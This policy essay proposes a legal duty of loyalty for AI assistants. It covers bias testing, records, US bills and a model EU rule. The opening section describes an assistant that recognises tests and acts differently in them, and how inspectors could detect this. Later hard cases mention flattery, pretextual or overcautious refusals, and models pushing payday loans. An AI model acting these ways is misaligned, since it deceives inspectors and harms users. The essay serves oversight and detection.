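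Logs of real conversations help inspectors tell whether the assistant recognises tests and behaves differently in them. If it recommended the partner hotel in 30% of test conversations but 45% of similar real ones, inspectors would have good reason to suspect that it does. The difference wouldn't be proof, since real travellers may want different things. To check, inspectors could resend real requests to the assistant with personal details changed.

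### Privacy and trade secrets

The privacy objection is strongest for logs. People tell assistants about their health, debts and relationships, and removing their names doesn't make the conversations anonymous. An authority that collected millions of them to investigate hotel commissions would create a bigger risk for users than the one it was trying to reduce.

An authority rarely needs to see large numbers of users' conversations. The provider could count how often the assistant recommended partner hotels, for example, in relevant conversations and hand over only the totals. The authority would then check the counting on the provider's premises, using a few hundred randomly chosen conversations with identifying details removed. It could also ask users to volunteer their own conversations, although volunteers may not be typical users. Contracts, system instructions and training objectives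 contain little or no personal information about users, so privacy is a poor reason to withhold them.

For those records, providers are more likely to cite trade secrets. Their instructions and training methods are costly to develop, and rivals could copy them. Hotels may not want competitors to learn what commission they pay. Sellers who knew an assistant's exact criteria could also rewrite their web pages to exploit them, which would make the advice worse.

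These are good arguments against publishing the records, but they are much weaker against showing them to an authority that must keep them confidential. The European Commission can already demand data and explanations about ChatGPT under the DSA. Researchers and campaign groups can give less assurance that they will keep the records confidential, because a leak is harder to punish and some of them work with competitors.

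A provider can also protect its secrets by running the comparison itself, under supervision. The inspector would supply the requests, the provider would run them with and without the commercial instructions and payments, and the inspector would take away only the answers, not the model or its training data. The inspector would have to make sure that the provider hadn't prepared a less biased copy for the test. To check this, the inspector could, for example, send the same requests from ordinary accounts on the same day and compare the results.

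## How to write a loyalty duty that can be enforced

Tests and records can show that an assistant favours hotels that pay commission, but whether its provider has broken the law depends on how legislators word the duty. They can write a broad duty to put users first and let judges apply it, or list specific practices and add a general clause to cover practices not on the list.

### The case for a broad duty

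A fiduciary is someone legally required to put another person's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. The American law professor Jack Balkin argued that companies such as Facebook, Google and Uber should have similar duties, because people trust them with sensitive information. These "information fiduciaries" would owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, as Tuch explains in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*. In 2018, more than a dozen Democratic senators put the idea into a privacy bill, which never became law.

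Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, two American privacy scholars, applied loyalty to design as well as data, arguing that companies should not build technology that conflicts with the best interests of the people who trust them. Anthony Aguirre and co-authors extended the idea to AI in 2020. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that it minimises conflicts of interest, makes them visible and puts users' interests first.

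The best argument for a broad duty is that nobody can list every way to betray a user. Riedl and Desai describe a human agent whose client expects to pay $10,000 for an order. The agent gets the goods for $1,000 less, charges the client $10,000 anyway and keeps the difference. A duty of loyalty prohibits this even though the client never forbade it.

A breach of a broad duty can also be easier to prove in one respect. A lawyer who uses a client's secrets to trade shares breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing, as Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief. An authority enforcing such a rule wouldn't have to show that the average traveller would have booked another hotel, which is the hard part of a case under the UCPD's general clause.

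The Stanford brief proposes four obligations for companies that develop or deploy agents:

- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions;
- don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests;
- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to more;
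- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, such as financial ones.

These duties would apply only when an agent acts with authority that the user has delegated, and at first they would mainly cover health care and finance. Genasci Smith and colleagues take the limit to delegated authority from the 1974 American pension law, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions.

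Supporters of a loyalty duty disagree about whether it needs a new law. Genasci Smith and colleagues think it does, because ordinary agency law requires the client to control the agent's actions directly, and users have no such control over a developer. *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* argues that American courts can start applying the duty now, without one, by looking at how a company markets and designs its assistant, how the assistant presents itself and how users rely on it. Marks, who wrote the paper, thinks Balkin's proposal failed because social networks have no defined purpose and users don't really delegate anything to them, whereas companies now sell AI systems as advisers and agents.

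Marks is right that assistants fit fiduciary law better than Facebook did. But a case-by-case inquiry could leave the provider of a general-purpose assistant unsure of its duties for years. Such an inquiry also depends on a tradition of judge-made law that most EU countries lack.

An inspector also can't tell from a broad duty what to look for. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law to analyse the problem but doubts that its usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will be enough. They may work poorly on software that acts at great speed and scale and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

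### The case for specific duties

EU consumer law starts with a list of banned practices. A company can read the list and know what to change, and an authority can often prove a breach without arguing about anyone's best interests. Clear wording also makes large fines easier to justify. The general clause is still necessary to cover practices that companies design to avoid the list.

Richards and Hartzog recommend combining the two approaches. Legislators would first state a general duty of loyalty and then add specific duties for areas such as personalisation and persuasion. The European cases support relying on the specific duties for everyday enforcement, because authorities moved fastest when they could compare a company's conduct with a fixed requirement or a plain fact.

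### Can a company serve users and shareholders?

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, made the best-known attack on Balkin's idea. They argue that directors of a company like Facebook already owe duties to its shareholders, and that what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. This conflict affects the whole business, because advertisers were Facebook's only paying customers. In *Symposium*, a summary of the article, they add that clients of doctors and lawyers understand the terms of the relationship, whereas surveys suggested that over two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know it classified their interests. They also fear that a fiduciary label would make legislators complacent about market power and stop them from pursuing stronger reforms.

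Tuch has two replies. First, Delaware law, which governs most of these companies, puts the duty to shareholders on directors, while Balkin would put the duty to users on the company. No one would owe both duties, and directors would have to make the company meet its duty to users as they would any other legal obligation. Second, courts rarely second-guess directors who say that treating customers well is good for the business. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock already operate with duties to both clients and shareholders. BlackRock managed $8.68 trillion for clients at the end of 2020, while its directors answered to shareholders.

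Tuch also replies that a company's temptation to exploit its clients is a reason to impose a fiduciary duty, not an obstacle to one. Tuch concedes that a strict duty could reduce a company's income.

Tuch has the better legal argument, but Khan and Pozen's economic point still holds, because a company that loses money by being loyal will keep looking for ways around the duty. How much it loses depends on the business. Advertising brings in only about 4% of OpenAI's revenue, so OpenAI's conflict of interest is much weaker than Facebook's was. Meta is closer to the case Khan and Pozen had in mind, because it plans to earn fees when its agent Muse completes a sale.

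### Bills in the United States

The AI AGENT Act is the nearest thing to a fiduciary law for AI agents. Senator Mark Warner published a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. It would give users the right to send an agent of their choice onto any online platform with more than 50 million American customers. In return, agents would have to act "with a duty of loyalty to their user", according to a summary by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026).

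The U.S. Senate's June text, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would forbid an agent to act in a way that benefits itself to the user's detriment, causes foreseeable harm, or goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. Agents would have to keep real-time records for the user, and their providers couldn't use the data for advertising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would register providers and count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

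Users couldn't waive these duties by any form of consent. This is stricter than the EU's proposed article 26, under which a user can approve a purchase that pays the provider a commission. But the June wording bans only conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent", which the text defines as the software. Software doesn't earn commissions, so the ban should name the provider and its partners. A court would probably read the ban as covering them anyway, but a provider's lawyers would certainly argue otherwise.

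Certification is another weak spot. A certificate from a recognised private body would create a presumption that the provider complies. The body would be barred from getting most of its revenue from a single provider, but one with five equally large clients would pass that test and still fear losing any of them. X's change of auditor under the DSA shows that an auditor can lose a large client.

Goodman (2026) argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that an honest mistake about what a user wants can be hard to tell from self-preferencing, and that no one can yet produce reliable records of why an agent did something. Goodman also argues that the FTC has been less independent since the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to fire its commissioners. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that the bill doesn't settle who pays when an agent misunderstands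 an instruction and books a far more expensive hotel than the user expected.

Most other American proposals list specific duties, usually for chatbots and often to protect children. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states by early 2026. A model bill from three consumer and privacy groups would regulate features likely to cause harms such as compulsive use and emotional dependence in minors (Fairplay, *People First Chatbot Bill*, 2026). In Congress, the GUARD Act, which covers age checks and disclosures, reached the Senate calendar in May (U.S. Senate, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025*). S. 5117, a bipartisan bill on chatbot transparency and consumer protection, went to committee in July (LegiScan, *US SB5117*, 2026).

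Washington's new chatbot law lets individuals sue, and Oregon's SB 1546 adds fixed damages, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* lists a 2025 North Carolina bill under the heading "Duty of Loyalty".

The federal bills are unlikely to pass. At a hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley called for new AI rules and promised a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their agents. That put him at odds with much of the Republican party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

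### A model duty

The draft below combines specific bans with a general duty of loyalty. It is written for EU law, where the GDPR already governs personal data, so it leaves out data use. An American version would need the data rules in the AI AGENT Act.

The assistant's provider should owe the duty, whatever legal category its service falls into. If another company developed the model, that company should share the duty only for commercial preferences that it built in or profits from. Tying the duty to a legal category could leave some assistants out. For example, the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, which puts it outside the DSA's ban on dark patterns because that ban covers only platforms.

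**2. Who is owed the duty.** The provider owes the duty to anyone who gives the assistant a task, including a small business. A café owner who asks the assistant to find a coffee machine is as exposed to a hidden commission as a traveller booking a trip. The European cases are no guide to protecting businesses that buy through a platform, because they protected only consumers and businesses that sell through one. The duty does not allow the provider to deceive other people for the user's benefit.

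**3. For which tasks.** The duty applies when the assistant recommends, compares, chooses or buys products and services, including financial ones, or influences whether the user leaves or cancels. It covers advice even if the user buys elsewhere. For example, the DGCCRF could act against Google's misleading hotel stars without showing that Google had sold a room.

The one exception is an assistant that sells only its own company's products and says so at the start of each conversation. It doesn't have to recommend a competitor, but the bans on lying and pressure still apply.

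**4. What is banned outright.** A provider may not:

- let payments, ownership links or expected revenue affect the assistant's choice, whether through its instructions, the order of its options or its training;
- have the assistant make false statements about prices, availability or alternatives;
- have it use emotional pressure or repeated requests when a user refuses an offer, leaves or cancels.

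The first ban covers what goes into the assistant's choice. An inspector can find a commission rate in a set of instructions more easily than prove which hotel the assistant would otherwise have picked. None of the three bans would require the authority to prove that anyone chose differently. The Commission took 28 months to decide the Google Search case under the DMA's fixed ban and 79 months to decide Google Shopping under competition law, although its earlier work gave it a head start on the DMA case.

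**5. The general clause.** A provider may not design, train or instruct an assistant to put the provider's or a third party's interests before the user's in a covered task. An authority would have to show a pattern that disadvantages users. If a test or the provider's own records show that the assistant favours sellers who pay, the provider must prove an innocent cause. A general clause can cover practices that are not yet on any list. Europe's consumer authorities used general rules to get Booking.com to disclose paid ranking more than two years before the specific ban on undisclosed paid ranking took effect.

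**6. What the provider must disclose, and when.** If the assistant chooses a seller that pays the provider a higher rate than the seller of another option that met the request, the user must see, before deciding, how much the provider earns and what the best such alternative costs. An agent that buys by itself must stop and ask the user first. A separate program can check the commissions after the assistant has chosen, so the assistant never has to see them. The law should specify where and when this disclosure appears, because the DGCCRF's 2020 survey found that 32 of 44 platforms broke the rules and that some had put their ranking information in the general terms and conditions.

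**7. What the provider must record.** For each covered task, the provider must keep the request, the options in the order the assistant received them, the choice, and the payments attached to each option. It must also keep every dated version of the instructions and the model. Because of Goodman's warning, the draft doesn't rely on the assistant's own explanation of its choice. Live settings matter most, because the code that X published for its feed left out 13 parts that the running system depends on, so reading all of it couldn't explain the results. Users may delete their conversations, and the provider then keeps only the totals.

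**8. Who may fine or sue.** The authority in the user's country may fine the provider, and the Commission may fine the largest providers. Consumer groups may ask a court for an order, and users may claim their money back. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that individual lawsuits alone would fail because users can't see the breach and each loses little. Groups can do more. Bits of Freedom got an Amsterdam court to order changes to Meta's feeds while the Commission was still investigating.

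**9. If the duty is breached, the court or authority must order a result that an inspector can measure.** For instance, it could require that the assistant's rate of recommending partner hotels change by less than two percentage points when commissions are removed. The order in Google Shopping required only "equal treatment", and nine years later the parties were still arguing about what that meant.

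The provider must also repay users what they overpaid, and pay a fine if it knew about the bias or failed to test for it. Suppose it diverted 100,000 bookings like the one in Lyon, gaining €2.8 million while users overpaid €3 million. If it has a one-in-eight chance of being caught, the repayment and fine together must exceed €22.4 million to make the scheme unprofitable, so the fine must be more than €19.4 million.

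### Four hard cases

**A paid recommendation.** In the original Lyon example, the two hotels suit the traveller equally well, but only the €140 one pays commission. If the provider's instructions favour partners, the draft's first ban clearly applies, whatever the assistant says about the booking. If the instructions don't favour partners but the assistant keeps choosing the €140 hotel, the provider has to explain why. The provider may still show a labelled advertisement for the hotel next to the answer.

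If the €140 hotel has thicker walls, the assistant may reasonably prefer it, because the traveller asked for a quiet room. The traveller must be shown that the provider earns €28 from this booking and that the other room costs €30 less. The traveller can then decide whether the quiet is worth the money, so no authority has to. Someone must still judge whether the €125 hotel "met the request" at all. A provider could interpret "quiet" so strictly that every cheaper hotel fails, and only a comparison across many bookings would reveal that.

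If a travel company builds an assistant on another company's model and tells it to favour partner hotels, the travel company is the provider and breaks the first ban. The model's developer doesn't, unless it takes a share of the commission or trained the preference into the model.

The reverse case, where the developer's training made the model prefer certain brands, is harder. A business that licenses a chatbot may have little insight into how it works or control over it (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). The travel company must still correct the bias once it knows, but it pays a fine only if it skipped the required tests. It will therefore want a contract that gives it test results and notice of changes to the model. It can't use its terms to shift responsibility to users. An Illinois bill from February would similarly bar businesses from disclaiming liability for harmful or misleading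 chatbot answers (Illinois General Assembly, *Chatbot Response Liability Act*).

A hotel chain's assistant that offers only the chain's rooms falls under the exception. Amazon is a harder case because its assistant, Alexa for Shopping, recommends goods from both Amazon and independent sellers, and can buy from other websites. Under the draft, the full duty applies because the assistant doesn't sell only Amazon's own products. Many shops fall between a hotel chain and Amazon, and for them a court would need something like Marks's inquiry into how the company presents the assistant.

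An assistant that refuses, on safety grounds, to give a user advice on self-harm isn't being disloyal. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, compares it with a doctor who turns down the same request, and nobody would call that doctor a bad fiduciary. The draft requires only that the assistant say it is refusing and not pretend that it found nothing.

A provider also can't use safety as a pretext. An assistant that declines "for security reasons" to help users cancel their subscription to it breaks the ban on pressure or the general clause.

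Refusals are hard to judge when they avoid a real risk and also benefit the provider. For example, an assistant might refuse to book on an unfamiliar site because the site could be fraudulent, and send the user to the provider's partner instead. An authority would have to check whether the assistant also refuses to use partners with the same warning signs. Warner's June draft has a sensible rule for a related problem. A platform may shut out an agent for security reasons, but it must report the reason to the FTC, and the agent's provider can appeal.

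Some refusals are only overcautious, as when Greenwood found a model turning down requests well within its instructions. Such refusals make the product worse, but without a conflict of interest they don't breach a duty of loyalty. No European case in this record concerned one.

**A wish that harms the user.** A user who is behind on rent asks for a €500 loan today. One lender charges €75 and pays the assistant's provider €20. A credit union charges €10 and pays the provider nothing, but takes two days. Under the draft, the assistant may not favour the first lender because of the €20. If it recommends that lender for its speed, it must show the user the €20 payment and the cheaper loan. In one experiment, models promoted payday loans to users in distress in nearly every trial, so this protection would matter in practice.

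Suppose the user has seen both offers and still wants the €75 loan. The draft lets the assistant warn them and then help. Loyalty to a competent adult includes respecting choices the provider considers unwise, and a rule that let assistants overrule users would be easy to abuse. But some requests are too dangerous to help with after only a warning. Erickson suggests weighing how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is immediate, and whether it falls on others. These factors are sensible, but they aren't a clear test, because two careful people could apply them differently to a gambler who asks for a betting site at three in the morning.

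Flattery raises the same difficulty. A user may want to hear that a weak business plan is brilliant. The general clause applies if the provider trained its assistant to flatter because flattery sells subscriptions, but the draft does not cover an assistant that merely gives users what they ask for. An authority would need the training records to tell which is true, and the slow progress of the TikTok case suggests that this could take a long time.

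### Objections

**Running the tests is cheap.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 32% in recommendations of a partner hotel, a provider needs about 8,400 answers with the commission and 8,400 without it, which would cost €840 at five cents an answer. The provider would also have to pay for record storage, staff for the tests and people to check the scoring, and it would have to repeat the test after each important change. Small providers could use a standard test from the authority, but the bans would still apply to them in full. A provider that earns the same from every option could skip the test, which gives companies a cheap way to comply.

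A serious objection to any rule that applies to every commission is that **users would get too many notices**. Under the proposed article 26, the household agent in the earlier example would have to interrupt its user 180 times a year. If a better-paying seller was chosen over another suitable one in a fifth of those orders, the draft would require 36 interruptions. That is still a lot, but each one would include a price that the user could act on. However, when a notice appears would depend on the provider's own list of suitable options, so inspectors would have to check that list.

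**Providers would be liable for bias they never intended.** They would have to correct it and repay users, but a provider that tested properly wouldn't be fined. It seems fair for a provider to give back money it earned from a fault in its own product.

Goodman's point about honest mistakes also has a partial answer, because honest mistakes should not tend to favor the provider. Suppose an assistant wrongly picks a more expensive hotel in 200 bookings, and half of the hotels it could have picked pay the provider commission. By chance, about 100 of the mistakes should benefit the provider, give or take 14. If 150 do, chance is not a plausible explanation. There may still be an innocent explanation, for example that hotels which pay commission also supply better descriptions, and the draft lets the provider show this.

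The model duty would threaten free services less than the AI AGENT Act, because it permits advertisements as long as they don't influence the assistant's choices. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the Act to strain businesses that rely on behavioural advertising and to push providers towards subscriptions or flat fees, which would leave people who can't afford a subscription with a worse assistant or none. OpenAI already promises that advertisements won't influence ChatGPT's choices, and its advertising business has still grown quickly, so a company that keeps such a promise would lose little if it became law.

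Commissions could also remain, preferably at one rate for all sellers. If both sellers in the dishwasher example paid 5%, the provider would earn €22.50 or €21.25, so its extra commission for picking the more expensive machine would fall from €22.50 to €1.25. Sellers would still pay for the service, but they could no longer buy a better place in the answer. Some free assistants may depend on selling better placement, and they would have to find other income or close. No European case shows how many assistants this would affect, because no authority has yet made a platform ignore its commissions when it ranks offers.
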